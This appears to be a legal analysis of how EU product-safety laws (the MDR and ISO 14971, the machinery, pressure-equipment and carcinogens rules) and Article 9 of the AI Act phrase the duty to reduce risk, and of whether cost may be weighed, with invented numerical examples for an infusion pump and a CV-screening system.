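CEN adopted the 2019 edition without annexes linking it to EU law and withdrew its 2012 edition. For a time, the MDR had no harmonised standard on risk management. BSI reported that the Commission regarded the latest edition of a standard as the state of the art, whether or not the Official Journal listed it. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to use the 2019 edition, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity.

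CEN approved the missing annexes on 27 October 2021 and published them that December as amendment A11. Annex ZA covers the MDR and Annex ZB the IVDR. CEN attached a condition to the use of the standard instead of listing deviations. The manufacturer's policy must ensure that its criteria for acceptable risk comply with the regulation's requirements. CEN explains in a note that manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", reduce them "to the lowest possible level" or "minimize" them, depending on the wording of each requirement. A company selling in the EU therefore has to follow the wording of the law, even though ISO offers a choice of policies.

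Annex ZA does not mention economic considerations. CEN neither repeated nor retracted its 2012 claim that the law leaves no room for them.

A table in Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to points 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 of the MDR's Annex I. It omits point 1 and point 2, which defines "as far as possible", and CEN states that the standard does not address requirements missing from the table. CEN adds that, for most of the listed requirements, the standard covers the process but not its "device-specific execution". The pump maker can therefore use ISO 14971 to show that it has a proper procedure for reducing risk, but not that it has reduced the risk from air bubbles far enough.

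Experts disagree about whether the standard still conflicts with the law. Van Vroonhoven wrote in 2019 that no content deviations remained. Grand Avenue's *Risk Management for MDR*, another version of NAMSA's comparison, still finds that the standard doesn't require a manufacturer to reduce an acceptable risk any further, whereas the MDR requires it to reduce every risk as far as possible. Both views are defensible, because a manufacturer can comply with both texts by writing the MDR's rule into its policy, but one that chooses ALARP, as the note to clause 4.2 permits, could satisfy the standard and breach the regulation.

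Annex ZB adds some evidence on whether "as far as possible" excludes cost. In it, CEN lists "reduced to a level as low as reasonably practicable" among the IVDR's own phrases. The legislators therefore used both formulas in the same 2017 regulation, which suggests that they meant different things by them. The evidence is modest, because drafters of earlier device laws varied their wording without any apparent purpose.

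The amended standard gives a presumption of conformity only while the Official Journal lists it. The Commission added it to the list for the MDR in May 2022. A standards catalogue still showed CEN's amended edition as current in April 2026.

### Do companies still weigh cost?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that an impracticable duty encourages companies to hide their reasoning. They report that some consultants advised clients to conceal their cost-benefit analyses. Their evidence is the BONEZONE column in which Anastassova told companies that wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose" and keep economics out of the risk analysis.

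The advice may be more innocent than they suggest. Anastassova also mentions "business risks", which could mean delays or lost sales, and according to CEN's summary, the standard does not cover business risk management. In the same column she tells manufacturers to show that they considered and implemented every possible risk control option. Whatever she intended, a separate document would make it harder to detect that a manufacturer had weighed costs. A notified body that examined only the risk management file would not see them. If the company had rejected a measure because of its price, it would have to give another reason in the file or leave the measure out.

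Other evidence is indirect. BSI acknowledges that a device's cost may influence the evidence on the state of the art. *Risk Reduction AFAP*, an undated page of practitioner guidance, goes further, claiming that any threshold for acceptable risk necessarily reflects economic limits. It also argues that delaying a device to make it safer than society expects can harm patients who need it. By contrast, StarFish Medical's *Medical Device Risk Management*, a later page from Anastassova's firm, acknowledges the ISO note on ALARP but still teaches that "as far as possible" excludes economic impacts from the decision.

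None of these sources describes a real case of a company rejecting a measure, and no known survey shows how often this happens. Cost probably still plays a part. Engineers know their budget when they sketch a design, so they may never propose a measure that is too expensive, and the file would then not mention it. An assessor would also struggle to prove that a company had stopped too early. Bills considers it difficult, if not impossible, to show that a risk is as low as possible, because a company could always add another control for some tiny improvement.

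### A worked example with four safety measures

A hypothetical infusion pump, much more dangerous than the one in the earlier examples, causes 10 deaths a year across all the hospitals that use it. The manufacturer is considering four measures, and the benefit of each is what it adds once the earlier ones are in place. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost per year | Further deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
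|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dose limit in the software | €0.2m | 6 | about €33,000 |
| B. Flow sensor | €10m | 3 | about €3.3m |
| C. Second flow sensor | €40m | 0.5 | €80m |
| D. Cap on the flow rate | nothing | 0.4 | nothing |

Measure D has a different drawback. Doctors sometimes need to give a drug very quickly, and with the cap 30 more emergency patients would die each year. Suppose that preventing a death is worth €2m.

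**A break-even test** requires only A. A prevents six deaths, worth €12m, and costs €0.2m. B prevents three deaths, worth €6m, but costs €10m. C costs €40m for a benefit worth €1m. D costs no money and prevents 0.4 deaths, worth €0.8m, but the 30 lives lost are worth €60m.

**ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3** requires A and B. The manufacturer must spend up to three times the value of the risk removed, which raises the limit for B to €18m. C is not required because its limit is only €3m. D is not required either, provided that the lost lives count as part of the sacrifice.

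The MDR's formula requires A, B and C. The second sensor works and does not reduce the benefit to patients, so the manufacturer must include it despite its €40m cost. The manufacturer may leave out D because it would cause far more deaths than it prevents. BSI similarly says that a manufacturer should keep adding controls until further ones would no longer reduce the risk or would worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

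**A literal duty to reduce risk as far as possible** requires all four, because each one reduces the deaths that the pump causes.

| Rule | Measures required | Cost per year | Deaths caused by the pump | Emergency patients no longer saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | A | €0.2m | 4 | 0 |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | A, B | €10.2m | 1 | 0 |
| MDR | A, B, C | €50.2m | 0.5 | 0 |
| Literal "as far as possible" | A, B, C, D | €50.2m | 0.1 | 30 |

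Under the literal duty, 30.1 people die each year from the pump or from its limits, three times as many as if the manufacturer had done nothing. The MDR's formula avoids that outcome if "benefit-risk ratio" means the balance between benefit and risk. If it means a literal ratio and the pump saves 1,000 lives a year, the formula would require the cap, because the cap cuts the remaining deaths by 80% and the lives saved by only 3%.

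The ALARP result is the same for any factor from about 1.7 to just under 40, and HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely. The result depends more on how the company groups the measures. If it assessed the two sensors as a single €50m package, they would prevent 3.5 deaths, a benefit valued at €7m. Three times that is €21m, so the company could reject both sensors, even though the first one passes by itself.

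### How the state of the art could excuse the second sensor

The MDR's formula requires C in the example because the calculation does not depend on what other manufacturers do. If a harmonised standard for infusion pumps specified a dose limit and one flow sensor, and competing pumps had the same, the manufacturer could fit A and B, choose the standard as its end-point and stop. Its pump would then have the same measures as under ALARP with a factor of 3.

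The committee's guidance supports this approach. Van Vroonhoven writes that compliance with a device-specific standard can show that the corresponding risks are acceptable, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. The 2013 edition of ISO's guidance gave the example of leakage current, which escapes from equipment and could pass through a patient. If a device met the limits in the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, the manufacturer did not need to manage that risk any further.

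If the pump standard omits a second sensor because it would cost €80m per death prevented, the manufacturer benefits from a cost-benefit judgement that it never made and does not have to defend.

This excuse could fail if there is objective evidence against it, such as the reports of adverse events, product recalls and complaints that ISO's 2013 guidance mentioned. With A and B in place, the pump still causes one death a year, and the second sensor would prevent half of these deaths. If incident reports showed that patients were dying because the only sensor had failed, the manufacturer could not rely on the standard alone.

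A single safer competitor, such as a pump with two sensors, might also raise doubts about a device. One unusual pump should not change the state of the art, but BSI compares a device with the available alternatives. It warns that a device may fall short of the state of the art if it is more likely to cause harm than an alternative and has no extra benefit to make up for it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that the concept of the state of the art is nearly circular, because it is unclear whether standards should follow it or define it. Each pump manufacturer could leave out the second sensor because the others do. A second sensor might then never become normal practice, even if its price fell sharply.

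The benchmark can also work against manufacturers, because they have to update their criteria for acceptable risk when the state of the art changes. If a second sensor became accepted practice, the manufacturer would have to add one, even though the ALARP calculation would never have required spending €80m to prevent one death.

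## How do other EU safety laws phrase the duty?

EU legislators have used both formulas. Machinery law has required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" since 1989, while the law on pressure equipment, such as boilers and pressure cookers, requires them to reduce hazards "as far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission tells machine makers that cost is relevant under their law too, even though the contrast in wording suggests that "as far as possible" is the stricter duty. The directive on carcinogens at work, which requires employers to do what is "technically possible", has the wording that best excludes cost.

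The current machinery law is *Directive 2006/42/EC*. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces it from 20 January 2027 and, in the text reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, drops "as far as possible" from the main duty. *Directive 2014/68/EU* covers pressure equipment, and *Directive 2004/37/EC* covers carcinogens at work.

| Law | Wording of the duty | Where it appears | Mention of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
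| Machinery Directive (2006) | "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" | Annex I, section 1.1.2(b) | "technical and economic requirements", in recital 14 |
| Machinery Regulation (2023) | "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks" | Annex III, section 1.1.2(b) | None in the duty itself |
| Pressure Equipment Directive (2014) | "eliminate or reduce hazards as far as is reasonably practicable" | Annex I, point 1.2 | "technical and economic considerations", in the opening observations of Annex I |
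| Carcinogens Directive (2004) | reduce exposure to "as low a level as is technically possible" | Article 5 | None in the duty itself |

None of these four duties contains a benefit-risk qualifier like the one in the MDR.

### The Machinery Directive

The Machinery Directive of 2006 sets out three steps: safe design, then "the necessary protective measures", then information for users. Device law probably borrowed these steps from the directive's 1989 predecessor. The stated aim is to eliminate any risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, from transport to scrapping.

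Two other provisions soften this. Under a general principle in Annex I, the essential requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes their objectives impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible. Under recital 14, manufacturers should also apply the requirements "with discernment", taking account of the state of the art and of "technical and economic requirements".

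Machinery law has no general rule for weighing a machine's benefits against its risks. The Commission explains that the Machinery Directive is mainly about safety and leaves performance to the market, since buyers can choose a machine that suits them. Manufacturers still don't have to make a machine so safe that it can't do its job, because the machine must be fit for its function. For example, accessible parts must have no sharp edges "insofar as their purpose allows", which permits a sharp blade on a saw.

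### The Commission's guide on cost

The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) uses recital 14 to bring cost into the duty. The directive does not define "state of the art", but the Commission considers it clear from the recital that the term has both a technical and an economic side. A manufacturer must use the most effective technical means available at the time "for a cost which is reasonable". Whether a cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that category of machinery and the seriousness of the harm.

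Cost therefore matters more when the possible injury is minor and the victim would fully recover. For a risk of death, the Commission describes the cost "barrier" as extremely high if an adequate technical solution already exists, but it gives no figure or formula. Manufacturers need not use solutions still at the research stage or not generally available, but they must adopt better ones once these become available at a reasonable cost. A company that makes a series of machines to one design must then upgrade the design, but is allowed time to make the change.

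Like ALARP, this duty balances cost against safety, but the Commission also compares the cost of a safety measure with that of the machine. In an invented example, a light curtain, which stops a press when a hand breaks a beam of light, costs €2,000. It would add about 3% to the price of a €60,000 industrial press but more than double the price of a €1,500 bench press. If the curtain would prevent only bruises, the maker of the bench press would have a much better case for leaving it out. Under ALARP, the price of the press would not matter, so the answer would be the same for both if the risk were the same.

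The Commission's test can also be stricter than ALARP. If the infusion pump were a machine, its second air sensor would cost £40, 2% of the pump's £2,000 price, and would prevent deaths. The sensor exists and works, so the manufacturer would face the "extremely high" barrier and would probably have to fit it. Under ALARP with a factor of 2, the manufacturer could refuse. The results differ because ALARP multiplies the harm by its probability, while the Commission's passage on cost mentions only how serious the harm is. Probability may still count to some extent, since the Commission defines risk elsewhere in the guide as a combination of probability and severity. But it warns there that a risk can be serious even at a low probability if somebody could die.

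The guide is hard to reconcile with the position CEN attributed to the Commission in 2012, that the device directives left no room for economic considerations. The MDD and the Machinery Directive stated their main duty in nearly the same words, and both had a recital about economics. The Commission's best defence is that the two documents concern different decisions. In the guide, the Commission considers what a whole category of machinery can bear economically, whereas under ALARP as described in ISO 14971, each manufacturer could decide that its own device would become uneconomic. That explains part of the difference, but not why CEN excluded economic considerations altogether.

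The guide is not binding. The Commission stresses that only the directive and the national laws implementing it have legal force, although a committee of member states endorsed the guide's second edition in 2010. The guide is still good evidence that the ordinary meaning of "as far as possible" does not exclude cost. A device manufacturer could have used the same argument under the MDD. The argument is weaker under the MDR, because the Commission derives the economic side of the state of the art from a recital, and the MDR has no equivalent recital.

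### The new Machinery Regulation

The new wording, "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks", could be stricter than the old. A manufacturer must first try to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that cannot burn. It may settle for a lower risk only if removal is impossible, and "minimise" has no qualifier. But the drafters of device law used "minimise" and "reduce as far as possible" almost interchangeably, so the change may be only editorial.

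For one kind of risk, the European Parliament and Council clearly wanted less than the technical maximum. In recital 25, on malicious third parties who interfere with a machine's safety, they call for "proportionate measures". They do not specify what the measures should be proportionate to, but cost is an obvious candidate.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, which may show whether cost still counts under the duty to reduce risk. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering protection against cyber attacks, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None of them deals with the general duty to reduce risk, so it is not yet clear whether the new guide will keep the passage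 on reasonable cost.

### Pressure equipment

The Pressure Equipment Directive also has three steps, but its wording is softer. The manufacturer must eliminate or reduce hazards as far as is reasonably practicable, apply "appropriate" protection measures against the hazards it cannot eliminate, and, where appropriate, inform users of those that remain.

The more important difference is where each law mentions cost. Under the opening observations of Annex I, all the essential requirements must be interpreted in light of the state of the art, current practice, and "technical and economic considerations" consistent with a high degree of protection. The MDD has nearly the same sentence in a recital, but here it is part of the binding annex. A boiler maker can therefore rely on cost directly, whereas a machine maker has to argue that a recital changes the meaning of "possible".

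This duty differs from British ALARP. The directive does not mention gross disproportion, and *Edwards* does not bind the Court of Justice when it interprets EU law. Under the directive, cost counts only if the result is consistent with a high degree of protection, a condition that ALARP lacks.

Much of the annex also leaves manufacturers little room to argue about cost. The directive covers all pressure cookers, for example. If a lid opens quickly, the manufacturer must fit a device that prevents anyone from opening it while the pressure or temperature is dangerous. If the cooker could foreseeably exceed its pressure limit, it needs a suitable protective device, such as a safety valve. The manufacturer must also use safety factors that "eliminate fully" any uncertainty about materials, stresses and operating conditions. Price might influence which lock the manufacturer chooses, but it must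 still fit one. "Reasonably practicable" matters for measures beyond these requirements, such as a heavier lid that would make an already unlikely burst slightly less likely.

The European Commission's guidelines on this directive are also not binding, but they normally represent the unanimous opinion of the member states, so a guideline on cost would carry considerable weight in a dispute.

### "Technically possible" in the carcinogens directive

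According to EU Monitor's summary, the carcinogens directive requires employers to replace a carcinogen with something less dangerous in so far as is technically possible. If they cannot, they must use it in a closed system. If that is not technically possible either, they must keep exposure as low as is technically possible. The directive also limits exposure to particular substances, and EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, says employers may not exceed these limits in any case.

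The duty to reduce exposure still applies below the limits. Suppose silica dust in a stone-cutting workshop is at 60% of the limit, and enclosing the saws would cost €300,000 and reduce it to 20%. The employer already complies with the limit, but the directive's wording requires it to enclose the saws because this is technically possible. Under ALARP, the employer could compare the €300,000 with the number of cancers the enclosure would prevent.

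There is a good textual argument that "technically" excludes cost. The legislators name technical and economic factors separately in the Machinery Directive and Pressure Equipment Directive, which would be unnecessary if "technical" included "economic". The committee behind ISO 14971 made the same distinction in 2007. If "technically possible" has its usual meaning in this field, an employer cannot refuse a measure just because it is expensive.

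The directive's legal background supports this reading. A codified text from the Council of the EU confirms that the directive is one of the laws under the 1989 framework directive on worker safety. The framework directive's recital on economic considerations and the Advocate General's opinion in *Commission v United Kingdom* both count against weighing costs.

However, this argument rests on wording and context, and an employer could still appeal to proportionality if a measure were ruinously expensive and barely reduced exposure. The employer could also dispute what is technically possible. For example, an enclosure that works in a laboratory may not be possible in the workshop if it would stop workers from changing the blade.

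### Why do the phrases differ?

The severity of the hazard does not explain how strict the duty is. A strict duty makes sense for carcinogens, which can kill people years after exposure. But a bursting boiler can kill several people at once, and its manufacturer has a less strict duty than the maker of a machine that can only pinch a finger.

At the boundary between the Machinery Directive and the Pressure Equipment Directive, the general duty becomes softer as the hazard grows, although the detailed requirements on strength and protective devices become stricter. The Pressure Equipment Directive sorts equipment into categories I to IV by increasing hazard, and excludes anything in category I or below that the Machinery Directive covers. If a packaging machine contains a small pressure vessel in category I, the Machinery Directive therefore applies, and the manufacturer must reduce the risks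 "as far as possible". If the vessel is large enough for category II, the Pressure Equipment Directive governs the pressure hazard, and the standard becomes "as far as is reasonably practicable".

The dates of the laws do not explain the difference in wording either. The 2014 pressure equipment law uses "reasonably practicable", while the 2006 machinery law and the 2017 medical device law both use "as far as possible". The IVDR, also from 2017, contains both phrases.

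The most likely explanation is that each law inherited its wording. The 2006 directive recast earlier machinery law, and the Commission says it made no radical changes. The 2014 pressure directive also recast an earlier law, from 1997. Drafters who revise a law usually start from the old text, and manufacturers and standards bodies used to a phrase have little reason to want a new one.

Product law and worker law also have different purposes. The Machinery Directive is based on the EU's power to create a single market, and member states may not set stricter design requirements, whereas worker safety directives set minimum requirements that member states may exceed. "As far as possible" is therefore both the least and the most that a country can require of a machine's design, while "technically possible" is only a minimum. A country that found the machinery standard too lenient could restrict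 how people use a machine, for instance by setting a minimum age for operators, but could not require changes to a machine that complied with the directive.

Legislators were not always careful with inherited wording. The general part of Annex I to the Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", an operator's discomfort and fatigue "to the minimum possible", and a seat's vibration to "the lowest level that is reasonably possible". They probably did not want three different standards, which weakens any argument that depends on a single word such as "reasonably". The case for considering cost under pressure equipment law is stronger because it also rests on an explicit reference to economic considerations.

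### How much does the wording matter in practice?

Most manufacturers rarely have to interpret these phrases, because they can look to harmonised standards instead. The standard for a particular kind of machine lists its significant hazards and specifies protective measures against them. In its machinery guide, the European Commission treats the resulting level of safety as a benchmark for all manufacturers, including those that do not follow the standard. A manufacturer may use a different solution only if it is at least as safe. If a standard for presses required a light curtain, a manufacturer would have to provide equivalent protection whether the law required what is possible or what is reasonably practicable.

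Manufacturers also have a procedural reason to follow the standard. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product without a notified body. For the more dangerous categories listed in Annex IV, it can still do so if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise, it needs a notified body. The wording of the duty therefore gets less scrutiny before sale than in device law.

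The wording becomes important again when a standard does not settle what the manufacturer must do. The Commission mentions two such cases. A machine may have a hazard that its standard does not cover, or the standard may offer several solutions without criteria for choosing between them. The manufacturer must then carry out its own risk assessment. A standard can also become outdated between revisions, which normally take place every five years.

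The new Machinery Regulation replaces "as far as possible" with "minimise", which will test whether new wording alone changes what manufacturers do. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the European construction equipment industry's association on a meeting in April, describes a review of the existing standards. The review covers only new or updated requirements, notably those on AI-based safety functions, cybersecurity, autonomous behaviour and machines that roll over. CECE does not list the change of wording among them. If a standard has gaps, the Commission will cite it with restrictions rather than reject it. Most conventional machines will therefore probably keep the same guards and sensors.

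Manufacturers of machines with AI-based safety functions have less guidance. According to IBF Solutions, the editorial group for the Commission's new guide had not fully approved the draft text on these functions by October 2026. Where the standards also have gaps, each company must work out for itself how far to go to "minimise" the risk.

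## What does "as far as technically feasible" mean in the AI Act?

The AI Act requires the company behind a high-risk AI system to eliminate or reduce the system's risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. On the most natural reading, the company cannot leave out a workable design measure because of its price. Some scholars instead think the final wording lets companies weigh costs against benefits. No court has settled the question, because the duty does not yet apply, and the European standard meant to support it is still a draft.

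Article 9 places this duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The organisation that then uses the system is the deployer. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives examples of high-risk uses, such as sifting CVs, grading exams and scoring credit. Providers must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A CV-screening system rarely injures anyone, but it can deny people a job because of their sex or age, and it is much harder to put a monetary value on that harm than on an injury.

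### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council and the European Parliament each drafted amendments, and the three institutions then negotiated the final text. In the table, the draft wording comes mainly from Fraser and Bello y Villarino, and the final wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which contains the consolidated text.

| Point | Commission (2021) | Council (2022) | Parliament (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
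|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Foreseeable risks | Risks "most likely to occur" that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" | "Reasonably foreseeable risks" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" |
| Measures | "Suitable" | No change reported | "Appropriate and targeted" | "Appropriate and targeted" |
| Residual risk | Judged "acceptable" | No change reported | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
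| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | No change reported | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against benefits | None | None reported | Yes | None |

The Commission took "as far as possible" from the MDR but left out the definition that limits it there. Parliament replaced the phrase in Amendment 269, and the final text keeps Parliament's wording almost unchanged. It also includes Parliament's reference to "appropriate and targeted" measures and a sentence from the Council that limits Article 9 to risks the provider can reasonably mitigate.

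Several other proposals failed. The Council would have covered only the risks "most likely to occur", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought perhaps too narrow. That wording could have excluded a rare failure, however many people it harmed. Parliament wanted an "appropriate and proportionate implementation" of the Act's requirements, but the final text has only "an appropriate balance". The negotiators also dropped "reasonably" from the judgement of acceptability. They did not adopt Amendment 273, which would have had providers weigh risk management measures against the system's potential benefits and intended goals.

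These omissions are evidence against reading a cost-benefit test into the duty to reduce risk. The negotiators had three suitable expressions available and used none in Article 9(5). They can't have objected to the word "reasonably", because they kept it in two neighbouring paragraphs. But "reasonably judged" may have looked redundant, since an unreasonable judgement could hardly satisfy the Act. The Court of Justice also declined, in *Commission v United Kingdom*, to infer much from the Council's refusal to adopt "reasonably practicable".

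The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its consolidated text, but none in Article 9.

### How the parts of Article 9 fit together

Article 9 limits the provider's duty in several places, and "technically feasible" is only one of them.

Article 9(3) limits the whole Article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or development, or through adequate technical information. This wording is the strongest basis in the text for arguing that cost counts. If the only way to reduce a risk were ruinously expensive, a provider could argue that the risk cannot reasonably be mitigated.

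The argument has limited force, because Article 9(3) determines which risks Article 9 covers, not which measures the provider must take. Suppose a provider can halve a risk with a cheap change to its software, and halve it again with an expensive one. The provider can reasonably mitigate the risk, so Article 9 applies to it, and Article 9(3) gives the provider no separate ground for refusing the second change.

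Taken literally, the paragraph would also impose the lightest duty on providers of the worst systems. A serious risk that nobody can reasonably mitigate would fall outside Article 9, so the provider would not even have to judge whether it was acceptable. A court would probably avoid this by reading the paragraph as a division of responsibility, under which the provider answers for what it can influence but not for everything a deployer might do.

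The "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) concerns the combined effect of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data governance, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, rather than a trade-off between safety and cost. These requirements can conflict. For example, to find out whether a CV-screening system treats ethnic groups differently, the provider may need to collect sensitive data about applicants, which creates a privacy risk. Article 9(4) requires providers to handle such conflicts in a way that minimises risks "more effectively". A measure does not upset the balance merely because it is expensive.

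**Article 9(5)** contains the main duty. The provider's measures must leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. In choosing the measures, the provider must ensure three things, which resemble the three steps in device law:

- It eliminates or reduces the risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development".
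- Where appropriate, it adds "adequate mitigation and control measures" for risks that it cannot eliminate.
- It gives deployers the information the Act requires and, where appropriate, training.

The AI Act is better read as requiring a provider to do what is feasible in design first, and then to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The three items "shall be ensured", and nothing in the paragraph makes them depend on the risk still being unacceptable. On this reading, a provider can't stop as soon as the residual risk is acceptable if it could feasibly do more. In 2012, CEN rejected the claim that medical device manufacturers could stop at that point. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and no further measure exists, the provider should not sell the system.

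The feasibility limit applies only to design and development. Measures added later need only be "appropriate" and "adequate", looser terms that let providers consider cost. A provider that wanted to save money would therefore have a reason to describe an expensive measure as one added later.

Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet these requirements. The Commission's draft put this reference in Article 9. As in device law, the reference can make cost relevant indirectly.

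### The case for cost-benefit analysis

The boldest reading is that the final text permits an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a provider adopts a measure only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl (2025) argue that the legislators abandoned the "as far as possible" principle and so allowed such an analysis. Chamberlain (2023) is often cited for the same view but was written before the text was final, so it supports the general approach more than any interpretation of the final wording. Göhsl (2025) discussed the subject from a law and economics perspective in *Risk Management under the AI Act*, a talk to the German Law and Economics Association in Bonn.

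The economic argument starts from the disappearance of "as far as possible". On this view, "technically feasible" refers to the design stage and sets no level of safety. "Appropriate" is too vague to set one either, so the required level depends on what "acceptable" means. The Act does not define that word, so it has to be interpreted in light of the Act's purposes, which under Article 1 include supporting innovation. Providers would abandon some useful systems if they had to spend more on safety than it was worth. On this argument, a risk is therefore acceptable once reducing it further would cost more than the reduction is worth.

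A similar argument applies to identifying risks. Providers must identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and "reasonable" is a familiar term from negligence law, where economists explain it as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent. On that basis, a provider could stop testing when another round of tests would cost more than the harm it could be expected to help prevent. This part of the argument is fairly convincing, because the Act itself uses the word "reasonably".

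The argument about reducing risk is weaker, mainly because of its interpretation of "technically feasible". The Commission's draft already required risk reduction through "design and development", so Parliament did not need a new phrase to refer to the design stage. If "in as far as technically feasible" sets no limit on how far the provider must go, the phrase is redundant, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a provision redundant.

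Innovation is also only one of the purposes listed in Article 1, alongside a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A list of competing aims cannot by itself show how the legislators balanced them. A break-even test would be weaker even than British ALARP. If the negotiators had wanted to go from "as far as possible" to less than ALARP in one step, they would surely have made that clearer.

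### Does Article 9 amount to ALARP?

Teichmann reaches a more demanding conclusion by comparing the Act's categories with the regions of the British tolerability diagram. In this comparison, prohibited systems, such as social scoring by governments, correspond to the intolerable region, high-risk systems to the middle region, and systems with limited or minimal risk to the broadly acceptable region. Teichmann concludes that providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until going further would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits".

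The comparison fairly describes how the Act varies its requirements with the level of risk, but it does not establish the legal test. Article 9 mentions neither gross disproportion nor practicability, and the source Teichmann cites for the claim, Maselli, Macchiaroli and Nesticò (2021), is about investment risk. The British duty also covers risks in every region of the diagram, whereas the AI Act imposes no duty to reduce risk for minimal-risk systems.

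A court might still use proportionality to excuse a provider from extremely expensive measures, as it might excuse a manufacturer under device law, but that exception would be narrower than the one Teichmann describes.

### Can a provider count the system's usefulness?

A safety measure can also make a system less useful, which is a different objection from cost. The MDR allows manufacturers to raise this objection through the benefit-risk ratio, but Article 9 of the AI Act contains no such ratio. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, criticises this omission and argues that the Act concentrates on preventing harm and ignores what society loses when people do not use AI.

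Ebers gives an example from medicine, where some opaque systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are much more accurate than transparent ones. A regulator that considered only the risks of opacity might prefer the transparent system, and patients would then receive worse diagnoses. The Act does not make clear whether a provider may accept some opacity for the sake of accuracy.

Ebers calls it "unclear" whether the Act allows risk to be weighed against utility, although others have reported Ebers as saying that the Act rules this out. Ebers argues that the legislators obviously did not want to eliminate all risk, so authorities should balance risk and utility when applying the Act. The criticism is therefore mainly about what the Act omits.

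A provider could fill the gap in two ways. It could treat lost usefulness as one of the costs of a measure when deciding which measures it must take, but this works only if Article 9(5) allows costs to count. Or it could argue that a residual risk is more acceptable when the system does more good, just as people accept more risk from surgery than from a tattoo. The word "acceptable" is broad enough for this second argument, though the failure of Amendment 273 counts against it. Even if accepted, the argument would affect only whether the provider can sell the system after taking the required measures, and would not excuse the provider from any feasible design measure.

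The provider has a simpler argument against a measure that would stop a high-risk system from doing its job. Such a measure would conflict with Article 9(6), which requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and it could hardly count as "adequate design".

### "Technically" as the only limit

The strongest argument for a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost is the word "technically". "Feasible" on its own could cover affordability. Ebers cites a classification by the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese in which the "feasibility approach" means reducing risk until the costs become unbearable. But the AI Act says "technically feasible", and when legislators name one kind of limit, readers normally infer that they meant to exclude the others.

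Other European texts support this inference, including the "technically possible" duty in worker protection law. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, a closely related dispute, the Advocate General had already used "technically feasible" for a test that excluded cost, though there is no sign that Parliament had his opinion in mind.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Their technical solutions must be effective and reliable as far as is "technically feasible", taking into account, among other things, "the costs of implementation". Article 9 uses the same phrase without mentioning cost, so the natural conclusion is that cost counts only under Article 50(2). A provider could argue that Article 50(2) instead shows that "technically feasible" is compatible with considering cost, but the legislators would have had no reason to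 add cost if the phrase already included it.

Parliament's amendment thus seems to have had the unexpected effect of excluding cost more clearly than "as far as possible" did. Fraser and Bello y Villarino welcomed Parliament's changes as a move towards reasonableness and away from the Commission's unworkable standard, and as a package they were. But the negotiators removed much of the package and kept "technically feasible". "Possible" is ambiguous, and the Commission reads it in machinery law as including reasonable cost. "Technically" would be much harder to read that way.

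A provider has two good replies. The first is recital 64 of the AI Act, which says that providers' measures should be "proportionate" as well as effective. The recital is weaker support than the one in the MDD, which explicitly mentioned economic considerations, and it cannot override Article 9. A court that wanted to excuse an extreme expense could still rely on it. Second, the provider can appeal to the state of the art if nobody else in the industry uses the measure.

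### A CV-screening system

Suppose a provider sells software that screens 500,000 job applications a year and rejects the weaker ones. It rejects 5,000 applicants, or 1%, whom a careful recruiter would have interviewed. The provider is considering three measures, and the figures for each assume that the earlier ones are in place. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Cost per year | Wrongful rejections avoided | Value at €100 each |
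|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stop marking applicants down for career breaks | €20,000 | 1,000 | €100,000 |
| B. Audit rejected CVs and retrain the system on the results | €500,000 | 2,000 | €200,000 |
| C. Pass every doubtful CV to the employer | €1m in employers' time | 1,500 | €150,000 |

A cost-benefit test requires only A. The audit costs two and a half times as much as the harm it prevents, and C takes far more of the employers' time than its benefit justifies.

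Under ALARP, whether the provider must carry out the audit depends on the disproportion factor. The provider can refuse the audit at a factor of 2, which limits required spending to €400,000, but must carry it out at a factor of 3, which raises the limit to €600,000. C is too expensive at either factor if employers' time counts as part of the sacrifice. Teichmann does not give a factor, and British practice offers little help in choosing one for lost job interviews because it developed around deaths and injuries.

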